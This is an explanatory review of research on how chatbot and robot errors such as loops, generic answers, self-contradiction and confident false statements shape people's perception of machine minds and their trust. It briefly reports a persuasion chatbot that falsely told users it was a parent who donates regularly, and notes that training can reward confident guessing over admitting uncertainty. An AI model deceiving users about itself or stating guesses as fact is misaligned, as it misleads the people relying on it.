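# How the mistakes of AI systems shape judgments of their minds and their trustworthiness

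## What people judge when they watch a machine fail

When people see an AI system make mistakes, they form opinions about what sort of mind it has, if any, and whether to keep relying on it. Suppose someone asks two chatbots whether a common painkiller is safe to take with alcohol. The first advises asking a pharmacist, then repeats that sentence until the reply runs out of room. The second gives four tidy paragraphs that include a daily limit and explain how the liver handles the drug, but the limit is wrong. The first failure is obvious and fairly harmless, while the second could hurt somebody and is hard for a reader without medical knowledge to spot.

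Researchers disagree about what people make of failures like these. Some expect the repeating chatbot to look mindless. Others think that some errors make a machine seem more like a person, that people interpret a machine's error as they would a person's, or that good wording outweighs the error. Testing these views requires separate measures of trust and of how much mind people see in a thing, as well as more specific categories of failure than "it got it wrong".

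### Agency and experience

Mind perception is the attribution of mental capacities to another being or thing, whether or not it has them. Researchers long assumed that people perceive minds along a single dimension, from no mind to a lot of mind. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, tested that assumption with online surveys about 13 characters, including a frog, a dog, an infant, several adults, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot built to socialise with people. Each survey covered one mental capacity or personal judgment, and respondents compared all 78 pairs of characters on it using a five-point scale. Someone who picked pain, for instance, judged whether a five-year-old girl is more or less capable of feeling it than a chimpanzee. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys.

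Gray and colleagues then correlated the ratings of the 18 capacities across the characters and found two dimensions using factor analysis, a technique for finding a few dimensions that underlie many correlated ratings. Experience, the perceived capacity to feel, covered 11 capacities, with hunger, fear, pain and pleasure at the top, and accounted for 88% of the variance. Agency, the perceived capacity to plan, decide and act, covered seven, including self-control, memory and planning, and accounted for another 8%. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

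The split matters because the two dimensions correlated with different moral judgments. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated with agency (r = 0.82), while reluctance to harm a character correlated with experience (r = 0.85). The split also means that a mistake could lower people's judgment of a machine on one dimension without affecting the other. A chatbot that loses track of a conversation gives people a reason to doubt its memory and planning, but no obvious reason to change their view of whether it can feel pain.

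Chatbots are hard to place in this scheme, though. The capacities they display most are thought and communication, which belong almost equally to both dimensions according to the factor loadings in the *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). Thought, for example, loads 0.73 on agency and 0.68 on experience. The survey had no character that could talk fluently without being a person or a god, so its data could hardly show whether these capacities belong more to one dimension than the other.

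Researchers now mostly use rating scales instead of pairwise comparisons. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) used two questions for each dimension, which people answered from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"). One agency question covered making plans and working towards goals, and the other covered exercising self-control. The experience questions covered physical or emotional pain and physical or emotional pleasure. The score for each dimension was the average of its two answers.

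Scales like these record what people tell researchers when asked. Banks and Li (2026) point out in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* that people may treat a machine as having a mind during a conversation and later deny believing that it has one.

### Where people place chatbots now

Ladak and colleagues had 975 US adults rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, with each person rating half of the list. The AI systems' average agency ratings ranged from 21.85 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39.42 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. ChatGPT scored somewhat below Cicero. An adult human scored 93.72 and a rock 4.01. The AI systems' experience ratings ranged from 4.86 to 16.87, and ChatGPT's was statistically indistinguishable from the rock's.

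Stone's (2025) results in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, a conference poster on a survey of 529 people, match Ladak's on feeling. Respondents rated ChatGPT below everything except robots on a factor called Experience. The two studies seem to directly contradict each other on the other dimension. Stone's respondents placed ChatGPT above infants and animals, and below adults, on a factor called Thinking, while Ladak's respondents placed every AI system below an ant on agency.

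People may see little agency in chatbots and still believe chatbots can think, most likely because studies measure the two with different questions. Half of Ladak's agency score is self-control. Cicero's score did not differ significantly from a human toddler's, which makes sense for self-control but much less for skill at Diplomacy. An ant pursues goals without being prompted, while a chatbot can seem clever without seeming to have any goals of its own. A study of errors could therefore get either result as its baseline, depending on the questions it uses.

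Newer and smaller samples fit the general pattern. Banks and Li surveyed 46 people at fairs, shops and a museum, who rated AI in general at 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience on a scale from 1 to 7. After talking with a companion chatbot for fifteen minutes, they gave it similar ratings of 3.92 and 2.29. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) put Ladak's four questions to 199 US participants, asking about the AI systems they use, and 66% answered zero for both pain and pleasure.

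Some studies report higher figures, and the sample and the wording both seem to matter. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), users of Replika, a companion app, gave much higher ratings of perceived mind than users of ChatGPT did (5.74 against 3.81, a gap of 1.19 standard deviations). The Replika users had chosen a companion, so the gap could reflect the users as much as the product. In a nationally representative US survey, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that 10% of people believed ChatGPT was sentient and 20% believed that some existing AI was. Yet *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* describes a study in which most US participants granted language models at least some subjective experience. A person could grant a model that much and still answer no when asked whether it is sentient.

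Studies of AI errors face a floor effect. If most people already rate a chatbot's capacity for pain at zero, no mistake can lower that rating. Any drop would have to appear in ratings of agency, or among people who start with higher ratings, such as Replika users.

Ratings of an AI system's mind may also be poor predictors of how much people blame it. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants to act as mock jurors in cases where an AI system had contributed to some harm, and 36% assigned the system itself a share of the fault. The size of that share barely correlated with their ratings of agency or experience (rank correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero). This need not contradict the strong link between agency and punishment in the 2007 data. Gray and colleagues compared characters as different as a frog and God, whereas Nguyen and colleagues compared people who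 were all judging similar machines. Nguyen's participants also gave their ratings for everyday AI systems instead of the one in the case.

### The intentional stance

A second line of research concerns how people explain what a machine does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting behaviour, which *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) summarises with everyday cases. A chemist who uses the laws of physics to predict how molecules will behave takes the physical stance. A driver who expects her car to slow when she presses the brake, because engineers designed it to, takes the design stance. Taking the intentional stance means explaining and predicting a thing's behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to it. A person can do this without thinking that the thing really has beliefs,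 because it may be the most convenient way to predict what the thing will do.

A failure can prompt people to switch from one stance to another. Marchesi and colleagues give the example of a phone owner who takes the design stance when the phone beeps, but may get annoyed when the voice assistant gives a wrong answer and ask it why it is so stupid. A wrong answer could also remind the owner that the phone is a machine.

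Marchesi and colleagues built the InStance questionnaire to measure the stance. It has 34 scenes, each a strip of three photographs of the humanoid robot iCub doing something ordinary, such as grasping or pointing. Under each strip are two sentences, one explaining the behaviour by a mental state such as curiosity and the other explaining it mechanically, for instance by calibration. Participants move a slider towards the sentence they find more plausible, and the slider's position becomes a score from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental).

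The 106 Italian speakers averaged 40.73, a mild lean towards mechanical explanations. Scene averages varied widely, from 10.07 for the most mechanical to 78.16 for the most mental. Answers also tended towards the two ends of the slider, as if people settled on one kind of explanation for each scene.

In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) gave the scenes to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that were most consistent with one another. These fell into two groups, scenes that included a human, which averaged 50.78, and scenes with the robot alone, which averaged 30.62. The robot was the same in both, so the situation or the particular pairs of sentences can produce a 20-point difference without any change in the machine.

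The questionnaire has two limitations for studying failure. Its scenes show a robot with a face and hands, which chatbots lack. The more serious problem is that its mechanical explanations include malfunction, so a scene in which the robot visibly breaks down might score as mechanical simply because the word "malfunction" is at the mechanical end of the slider.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

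Trusting a machine is different from seeing a mind in it. Trust is a person's expectation that a system will do well at the tasks they rely on it for. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they agree, on a scale from 1 to 7, with statements such as "I can count on this system".

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or delegating to it. In a common measure, people answer a question, see the system's answer, and then decide whether to change their own. Their reliance is the share of disagreements in which they switch. Reliance can differ from trust. For example, a programmer may accept code from a tool she distrusts because she has a deadline that night.

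Trustworthiness is a property of the system, not the user. It is the degree to which the system merits trust for a given task, and the simplest measure is its accuracy on questions with known answers. The literature uses the term loosely, sometimes to mean trust itself. For example, *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) lists trustworthiness among users' perceptions of a robot.

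Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness, and one can measure it by subtraction:

calibration gap = the accuracy a user expects − the system's actual accuracy

If a system is right 70% of the time, a user who expects it to be right 90% of the time has a gap of +20 points (overtrust), and a user who expects 50% has a gap of −20 points (undertrust).

People can follow a system exactly as often as it is right and still follow it at the wrong times. If a system gets 70 answers in 100 right and a user follows it 70% of the time, choosing at random when to do so, the two rates match, but on average the user accepts 21 of the 30 wrong answers and rejects 21 of the 70 right ones. A better test for such cases compares how often people follow the system when it is right with how often they follow it when it is wrong. The difference is zero for this user and would be 100 percentage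 points for an ideal one.

### Error rates and error patterns

It is far easier to tell a system's right answers from its wrong ones if the wrong ones fall in predictable places. An error rate only counts mistakes, so it doesn't show whether they are predictable. That depends on the error pattern, which is the kinds of mistake a system makes and where they fall. Suppose two systems each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. One errs at random, while the other is wrong on all 100 questions that involve dates and right on everything else. Somebody who double-checks only the dates will catch every error of the second system and about ten errors of the first.

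Engineers use stricter terms for what goes wrong. In a review of 52 studies of how people deal with robot failures, Honig and Oron-Gilad use *failure* for behaviour that departs from the ideal, normal or correct, *error* for the internal state that leads to it, and *fault* for whatever caused that state. For example, poor lighting (the fault) disrupts a robot's face recognition (the error), and the robot then behaves wrongly (the failure). People discussing chatbots tend to call all three "errors". Honig and Oron-Gilad also count unexpected behaviour as failure, because people sometimes mistake odd but deliberate behaviour for a malfunction. Users see only the failure and have to guess the error and the fault behind it.

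The guessing is harder with chatbots than with a robot in a dark room. Chatbots run on language models, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. A selection procedure then adds either the most probable token or a random one weighted by those probabilities, and the cycle repeats. Several familiar failures follow fairly directly from this process.

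A **loop** is a failure in which a system repeats the same words or actions without progress. After a phrase has appeared two or three times, the text looks like text that repeats itself, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the phrase again. Each repetition strengthens this effect, and always picking the most probable token makes it worse. Agents, which carry out actions such as running commands, can enter a loop when a failed command returns the same error message each time and the model responds with the same command.

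**Banality** is output so generic that it would fit almost any user or question. Language models favour probable wording, which is usually common wording. Training on human ratings of their answers can push them further towards safe phrasing that few raters dislike. Short prompts also contribute, because they give the model few details to work with.

**Inconsistency** means conflicting answers, claims or conduct from one system. Random selection alone can produce two different answers to the same question. So can a small change of wording, because it changes all the probabilities that follow. Long conversations make inconsistency more likely, because early statements may no longer fit into the text that the model processes, or may carry little weight in it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that accuracy can decline over many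 turns.

Failures on easy tasks have more varied causes. Earlier chatbots could write a passable sonnet but miscount the letters in "strawberry", partly because the model processes the word as a few tokens rather than ten letters. More generally, there is no strong reason to expect the same tasks to be easy for people and models, since what people find easy depends on bodies, senses and a childhood of practice, while what a model does well depends on its training data and on what its developers rewarded.

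The second chatbot from the beginning, which gave the wrong daily limit in tidy paragraphs, made a fluent error, a false statement in smooth, well-formed and confident wording. Every sentence in the training text carries information about grammar and tone, but the limit for one drug may appear in only a few, so the model learns form much more reliably than rare facts. When the model hasn't learned a fact, it still produces a next token, and the sentence still comes out well formed. Training that gives credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know" makes the problem worse.

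The categories overlap (a chatbot can contradict itself in excellent prose), and they describe single failures. The overall pattern, in which a system fails at tasks people find easy and succeeds at tasks people find hard, is called **jaggedness**. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) covers the coding agents that help with the company's own research. It estimates that they succeed at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, the long computations in which a model learns, but at only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

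Those two numbers show unevenness, but showing jaggedness also requires knowing how hard people find each task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) has figures that help a little. In October the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate was therefore 11 percentage points lower when the human time doubled, but differed by 54 points between the two kinds of work. The comparison is rough, since the two kinds of work may also differ in length, but it suggests that the time a job takes a person is a weak guide to whether an agent will manage it. In March the success rates for the same two task lengths were 23% and 13%, so a researcher who had learned by then which jobs to keep away from the agents would have needed to learn it again by the autumn.

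## Loops, banality and inconsistency as signs of no mind

Users learn from a system's mistakes which jobs not to give it, and they may also take those mistakes as evidence of what kind of thing it is. For example, a programmer who watches an agent run the same failed command for the ninth time may conclude that the agent isn't thinking at all.

On this view, people expect anything with a mind to respond to circumstances, have something of its own to say, and stay consistent over time. Loops violate the first expectation because the system doesn't give up on what isn't working. Banal answers violate the second because they don't depend on who is asking or what the system makes of that person. Inconsistency violates the third because the system's claims don't stay roughly the same even when it has learned nothing new. Each failure can weaken the impression of a mind by removing a cue that would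 have supported it, without proving that the system is mindless.

The best argument for this view comes from the intentional stance, which is worth taking only if it predicts a machine's behaviour better than something simpler does. If a chatbot has sent the same sentence four times, a user can predict the fifth message well by expecting another repeat, without attributing any beliefs to the chatbot. When a chatbot gives generic advice, guessing what it thinks of the user's problem adds nothing, because anyone else would have received the same advice. When a chatbot is inconsistent, a user who predicts its next answer from the belief it seemed to express a minute ago will often be wrong. In all these cases users have a practical reason to drop the intentional stance, even if they have never thought about whether machines have minds.

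*Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting* (Abubshait and Wykowska, 2020) also offers a psychological argument, based on a theory of anthropomorphism by Epley and colleagues. The theory holds that people attribute mental states to nonhuman things partly because they want to understand and predict them (effectance motivation). Repetitive behaviour leaves little to work out, so it should weaken this motive and lead people to attribute fewer mental states, while unpredictable behaviour should have the opposite effect. If this is right, repetition should make a machine seem less like it has a mind even when nothing has gone wrong.

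Loops, banality and inconsistency should mostly lower ratings of agency, since people attributed little experience to the AI systems that Ladak and colleagues studied. Banality may be a partial exception, because a banal answer could make the system seem uninterested in the user, and so unfeeling as well as unthinking.

A good test would ask people to rate the agency and experience of two versions of a chatbot that differ only in the failure. Ideally, a third version would make some other kind of mistake, to check whether people are reacting to that particular failure or to mistakes in general. No experiment on a modern chatbot seems to have done this for any of the three failures. The existing studies vary something close to the failure, or measure something close to perceived mind, so judging how much they support the view takes some care.

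### Loops

The most direct evidence on repetition comes from Abubshait and Wykowska's work with a robot. They were interested in gaze cueing, a laboratory task that measures how strongly people's attention follows someone else's eyes. The task needs many near-identical trials, and they suspected that this repetition would make a robot seem less like an intentional agent.

Each participant sat facing iCub, the humanoid robot from the InStance questionnaire, with a screen on either side of it. In every trial, iCub opened its eyes, looked at the participant, and then turned to one of the screens. Half a second later, a T or a V appeared on one of the two screens, and the participant pressed the matching key. The letter appeared on the screen iCub was looking at in only half the trials, so the robot's gaze did not predict the letter's location. Participants completed 96, 176 or 256 trials, depending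 on their group. They answered one half of the questionnaire beforehand and the other half afterwards, this time on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Trials | Average score before | Average score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 4.20 | 4.77 | +0.57 |
| 176 | 3.18 | 3.76 | +0.58 |
| 256 | 3.98 | 4.06 | +0.08 |

Abubshait and Wykowska expected scores to fall with more repetition, but the average didn't fall in any group. After watching the robot do the same thing 96 times, people were slightly more inclined to explain its behaviour in mental terms than at the start. After 256 times, they were about where they began. Taken at face value, the results suggest that a first encounter with a physical robot makes it seem more intentional and that enough repetition cancels the increase, which is a weaker effect than the first view predicts.

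Even the weaker effect is uncertain. The researchers had planned for 63 participants, but COVID-19 lockdowns stopped them at 27, and they excluded one as an outlier, which left fewer than nine people per group on average. Individual changes varied a lot, with standard deviations between 1.1 and 1.3. A rough calculation from these figures gives a standard error of about 0.6 for the 0.49-point gap between the shortest and longest groups, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

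Abubshait and Wykowska used Bayesian models to get more out of the small sample, but their conclusions are hard to reconcile. They give a 12% chance that the averages of the shortest and longest groups overlap, which suggests a real difference, yet put the chance of a real difference between those groups at only 30%. They also call the relationship linear, but the raw changes for 96 and 176 trials are practically identical, and a steady decline appears only after the model adjusts for people's starting scores.

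The design would limit the study even with a full sample. All three groups watched a repetitive robot and none watched a varied one, so the study compared a lot of repetition with even more. People in the longest group also spent more time on a dull task, and they may have been tired of the task rather than of the robot. iCub was also doing what the experiment required, whereas a chatbot stuck on a sentence is visibly broken. A real loop might therefore have a larger effect, or people might dismiss it as a passing fault and think no less of the system. The main outcome was the intentional stance, which is closer to agency than to experience, the two dimensions of mind perception, but isn't a rating of either.

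The participants' reaction times may show the opposite trend. People respond faster when the letter appears where the robot is looking, and the size of this advantage shows how far their attention followed its gaze. It averaged 7.65 milliseconds in the shortest group, 12.62 in the middle one and 15.26 in the longest. Abubshait and Wykowska put the chance of a true difference between the shortest and longest groups at only 60%. If the difference is real, people kept responding to the robot's eyes, perhaps more strongly, even though they didn't come to describe it in more mental terms. In that case, a drop in questionnaire scores wouldn't mean that people had stopped treating a machine as a social partner.

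Abubshait and Wykowska cite an earlier brain-imaging study, by Gazzola and colleagues, that is more favourable to the first view. Activity in a network involved in understanding other people's actions declined when participants watched a robot repeat an action, but not when they watched a human repeat one. This makes sense if people take repetition as a sign of mindlessness only in things whose minds they already doubt, which would not include a colleague who tells the same story twice.

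The evidence on repetition in chatbots is mostly complaints. In *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval*, Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues (2024) had 160 crowdworkers each talk to one of four chatbots that tried to persuade them to donate to Save the Children. All four ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model now several generations old. In optional comments afterwards, some users of each chatbot complained about repetition. Several said it made the replies less natural, and one said that a human "would mix things up a bit".

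The conversations also show that users can set off a loop without meaning to. Two of the chatbots had instructions or methods for not reusing facts, but these failed when users revealed little about themselves and kept refusing to donate. The developers hadn't tuned the chatbots for this, because the simulated users in their earlier tests shared more of their thoughts and feelings. A curt user may therefore get a more repetitive chatbot than a talkative user would, and think less of it.

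Still, these comments are weak evidence about perceived mind. People rated how natural the chatbot was, and the survey did not mention agency or experience. All four chatbots averaged between 3.4 and 3.6 out of 5, and all four repeated themselves, so there is no non-repetitive chatbot to compare them with. Repetition also did not spoil the impression for everyone. One user of plain GPT-3.5 said it was like talking to a human, while another found it stilted and full of recycled phrases.

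*I Hadn't Thought About That* (Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people who work on human-like AI. One believed that his chatbot's repetitiveness, along with the lack of a direct reward for users, had made it "boring" and "robotic" to them. This is one developer's opinion of what users thought, and the word "robotic" is a poor guide to beliefs about minds. The same developer applied it to communication by text alone, and Rizvi and colleagues point out that people also call autistic people robotic because they communicate differently. The word can express a dislike of someone's manner, so calling a chatbot robotic shouldn't count as rating its agency low.

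Users seem to find repetitive chatbots unnatural, but it is unclear whether they also see less of a mind in them. Even less is known about agents that get stuck on a failed command, because the studies of repetition cover a robot's gaze and a chatbot's phrasing, not a machine that keeps failing at a goal.

### Banality

People who ask a chatbot for personal advice often notice when the advice is generic. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people in the US to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had stirred up difficult feelings. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, replied to each problem with one short suggestion. For example, someone who had been anxiously looking for a job while living with their parents was advised to set up a daily routine with exercise and relaxation techniques, and to contact a mental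 health professional.

In the experiment, one group saw only the chatbot's suggestion. The other two first saw five seconds of "thinking", a sentence or two about the chatbot's intentions that stressed either emotional support or expertise. Participants who saw no thinking described the answers as "stock" or "generic", and some said the chatbot had made minimal effort or had no interest in them. They also tended to call it a machine or compare it to a search engine. Several people who saw the emotionally supportive thinking compared the chatbot to a friend and called it "real" or "human".

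Cox and colleagues used the same prompt to generate the suggestions for all three groups, so the advice was presumably about equally bland in each. Although the result seems to fit the first view, that bland advice makes the chatbot seem like a mere tool, blandness presumably doesn't explain the differences between groups. The groups differed in the sentence or two before the advice, which was enough to raise average ratings of the chatbot's empathy from 45.8 out of 100 without thinking to 55.6 with emotionally supportive thinking. Warmth ratings rose from 4.01 to 4.71 out of 7, while competence ratings didn't differ significantly.

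So whether people find an answer generic depends partly on the signs of attention that accompany it. The thinking text usually restated the user's problem, for instance by mentioning guilt about seeing too little of one's parents, which may have made the advice that followed seem more personal than it was. But some participants in both thinking groups were disappointed because the display had led them to expect something deeper, and one of them blamed the mismatch between the apparent effort and a "minimal and basic" response.

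Cox and colleagues measured empathy, warmth and competence, none of which is the same as agency or experience. Someone could find a chatbot cold and generic without rating its mind any lower. The study came closer to measuring mind perception when it asked participants, after both conversations, whether chatbots have intelligence and feelings. The answers didn't differ significantly between the groups. The researchers used this result to check that the groups were comparable, but because the questions came last, it also suggests that the thinking display changed how the chatbot came across without changing what people believed about chatbots in general.

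Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026), in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models*, ran four experiments with systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA. Some participants read short examples of a chatbot's answers, and others talked to one themselves. According to the researchers' own summary, republished by QOSHE as *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), ratings rose consistently after exposure, for agency and in some cases for experience too. The same team had reported the finding for ChatGPT three years earlier in *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023), so it isn't limited to recent models.

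More surprisingly, reading examples sometimes raised the ratings more than talking to the chatbot did. The researchers observed that many people who talked to it asked plain factual questions, as they would with a search engine. Selected examples could show humour, creativity or unusual reasoning. If that difference explains the result, it would support the idea that people credit a system with much of a mind only after they see it say something distinctive.

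The explanation is a conjecture, however. People did ask factual questions, but the experiments as summarised don't show that the questions caused the smaller increase. People may have read a short, polished example more attentively than the reply to a question they didn't much care about. Live conversations also expose people to weak answers that nobody would have selected as examples. Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by randomly assigning people to ask factual or creative questions, or by having one participant read the transcript of another's conversation.

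Even if the conjecture is right, it is more about dull questions than dull answers. A chatbot that gives the boiling point of water in one line has answered the question adequately. Banality is a failure when the question called for something more, as with the job hunter's anxiety. The QOSHE summary also describes live use as less effective at raising perceived mind, not as lowering it. The iCub results similarly showed a smaller gain where the first view would lead one to expect a loss. The QOSHE summary gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much smaller a dull conversation makes the gain.

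Banality could also affect whether people think a chatbot has feelings, even when its answers are accurate. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey about conversations with language models, in which a model's emotional expression and reflection on its own thinking did more to make it seem conscious than its apparent knowledge did. A generic answer can be knowledgeable and have neither. This suggests that bland advice would reduce the experience people attribute to a chatbot more than a factual error would, provided they had attributed any in the first place. But the same cue made a model seem more conscious to some respondents and less so to others, so removing emotional language from an answer could lower one user's rating and raise another's.

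Specific detail can have a similarly mixed effect. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, interviewed four people who had read GPT-4's advice on work-life balance. Two found it vague or very general. Another said more specific suggestions, such as a digital detox, seemed more human because a friend or adviser would offer something specific. But the same person felt the amount of detail made the answers less human-like.

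### Inconsistency

Those interviews were part of an experiment on inconsistency. Chatbots normally show one answer to each question, which hides the effect of random selection. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman expected that showing several answers at once would reveal the process that produced them, so that people would see the model as less human and trust it more appropriately.

The researchers recruited 19 people at their university, most of them graduate students, and assigned each one a single question. One question was about work-life balance, another was about who invented the lightbulb, a third was about whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, and the fourth was a logic puzzle. Every participant saw answers from GPT-4 in three formats: one answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in matching colours. The researchers set the model to vary its wording noticeably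 and asked participants to imagine that they had put the question to it on ten separate occasions. After each format, participants filled in questionnaires about trust, workload and anthropomorphism.

The puzzle produced the most serious kind of inconsistency. The only one of its three women with an elder brother is Clarissa, who has a brother and is the youngest in her family. Eight of the ten answers that the paper reproduces begin by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother because she is the oldest in her family. One of those eight then concludes that the answer is Clarissa, and another concludes that none of the women has an elder brother.

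The format had no statistically significant effect on trust or anthropomorphism. With 19 participants, this is weak evidence that no effect exists, and the experiment might have missed one for several reasons. Only five people had the logic puzzle. For the other questions, the ten answers mostly agreed on the main point and differed in emphasis and detail, so many participants saw little contradiction. Half of the participants saw the sets of ten first, so they already knew how much the model's answers could vary when they saw the single answer. The sample also leaned heavily towards computer science, and participants had little tendency to attribute human qualities to nonhuman things, so their ratings may have had little room to fall.

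The experiment also changed more than consistency, because it presented ten complete answers at once. A person might contradict herself over a week, but she couldn't produce ten answers simultaneously. The format was therefore a sign of a machine, and one might have expected it to lower the anthropomorphism ratings by itself. It had no detectable effect in either direction, which is only mild evidence against a very large effect.

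Participants' comments afterwards are more informative than the averages because they show that the same inconsistency can lead people to opposite conclusions. One person who got the logic puzzle dismissed the answers as "word salad" and saw no real thought behind them. Another who got the same puzzle gave the model the top score for being lifelike, citing all the different responses. A participant in the advice group said variation could seem human because a person asked the same question ten times will keep to the main point but answer differently each time.

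That last remark suggests that the first view needs to distinguish varied wording from contradiction. People vary their wording, examples and emphasis, so a chatbot that never did so would seem less human and look stuck in a loop. People are much less likely to give incompatible answers to a simple puzzle within a few minutes. It would be natural to treat varied wording as evidence of a mind and contradiction as evidence against one. The participant who found the puzzle answers lifelike doesn't fit this pattern, but five people are far too few to tell whether that reaction was unusual.

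The measure of anthropomorphism is another limitation. Swoopes and colleagues used part of the Godspeed questionnaire, a set of scales from robotics research on which people rate, for instance, how natural, machine-like, conscious and lifelike something seems. Its items don't separate agency from experience, so someone who decided that the model reasoned badly but sounded very human might give the same overall score as before, even though their view of its agency had changed considerably.

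Contradictions within a single conversation could well have a stronger effect than differences between separate attempts, because the user sees the chatbot go back on something it told them, but the evidence for this is even thinner. The donation study offers a loose parallel. One of its four chatbots told users that it was a parent and donated regularly, which is hard to reconcile with being a chatbot. Users gave it the lowest average rating for honesty, 3.2 out of 5 compared with 3.8 to 4.0 for the others, but rated it no less natural. Furumai and colleagues report that one user objected that it was trying to seem human, while another enjoyed its passion for the charity so much that they forgot they were talking to a bot. People can evidently notice that a chatbot's account of itself is inconsistent and treat this as dishonesty, which would be odd if they thought it had no mind.

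Forgetting also breaks the continuity that people expect of a mind. Cox and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a chatbot presented itself as either able or unable to remember users between conversations. People felt less judged by the forgetful version. Judging somebody takes some kind of mind, so the forgetful chatbot may have seemed to have less of one. People may equally have relaxed because it would not bring up later what they had said.

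## Errors that make a machine seem to have more of a mind

If people see less mind in a machine once they have nothing left to work out about it, a failure that puzzles them should make them see more. In Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*, the psychologist Nicholas Epley gives the example of a car. A driver infers nothing about a car that starts normally, but gets angry at one that won't start and attributes a mind to it.

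On the opposing view, people look for mental explanations when something surprises them, as errors often do. Supporters of this view can accept that a chatbot stuck on one sentence soon seems mindless, because the repetition stops being surprising. The two views conflict over errors that stay unpredictable. A chatbot that keeps contradicting itself should seem to have less of a mind if people look for stable beliefs, but more of one if surprise leads them to look for a mental explanation.

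### The wish to explain

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo set out the theory behind this view in *On seeing human* (2007). The theory includes three influences: how easily people's knowledge of humans comes to mind, how much they want company, and effectance motivation, the wish to understand and predict. Errors should mostly affect the last of these. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, effectance motivation depends on how anxious people are about their uncertainty and how important it seems to predict the thing's behaviour. An unexplained error in a system that somebody relies on could increase both.

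Waytz (2013), in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, suggests several reasons why attributing a mind might satisfy this wish. Seeing intentions behind a jumble of actions can turn them into a pattern, and knowing what something wants helps people predict what it will do next. People also know their own minds extremely well, so they can use them as a convenient model for anything unfamiliar. In *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, the argument has an extra step, in which unpredictable behaviour makes a thing seem autonomous and people who see autonomy then attribute other human characteristics to it.

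Attributing a mind to something seems to make people feel better informed about it. In one experiment that Waytz describes, participants wrote about animated shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot, describing two of them in human terms and the other two objectively. They felt that they understood and could predict the humanised ones better, though whether they could is an open question. Users may therefore keep the intentional stance because it feels like an explanation, even when they would predict a machine better by assuming that it will do the same thing again. This complicates the argument that they drop the stance when it stops predicting well.

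The main tests on machines are five 2010 studies by Waytz and colleagues. In one, people who reported more frequent computer malfunctions also thought of their computers as having more of a mind. This result is the closest to everyday errors, but it is only a correlation, and somebody who already thinks of a laptop as moody may remember more of its crashes.

Three of the other studies compared predictable gadgets and robots with unpredictable ones. Participants attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones, and brain regions associated with thinking about minds were also more active. In the remaining study, participants watched videos of a robot, and those who were paid for predicting what it would do anthropomorphised it more. This is the best evidence that wanting to predict a robot leads people to anthropomorphise it, because the payment changed participants' motive and presumably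 nothing about the robot.

Waytz gives no effect sizes for these studies, so it is hard to say how much unpredictability matters. Unpredictability also differs from error. A gadget can surprise its owner while working as its designers intended, and a calculator that always rounds down makes errors that anyone who knows about the rounding can predict.

Bad outcomes may themselves make people more likely to infer a mind. Morewedge tested this in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009) with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Participants more often believed that their partner was a human rather than a computer when the offer was unusually unfavourable than when it was unusually generous. This held even when the human partners had no money at stake, so greed can't be the whole explanation. In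 later experiments, participants were more likely to infer that another person had influenced a gamble when they lost than when they won.

In Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen*, Morewedge says that people who lose an important file may believe their computer is out to get them, but they rarely see any outside influence when files are easy to find. In the experiments, though, a participant who blames a bad offer on a human has decided that no machine was involved, which isn't the same as deciding that the machine has a mind. Chatbot users usually know they are dealing with a machine, and after a serious error they might direct the same suspicion at the company that made the chatbot.

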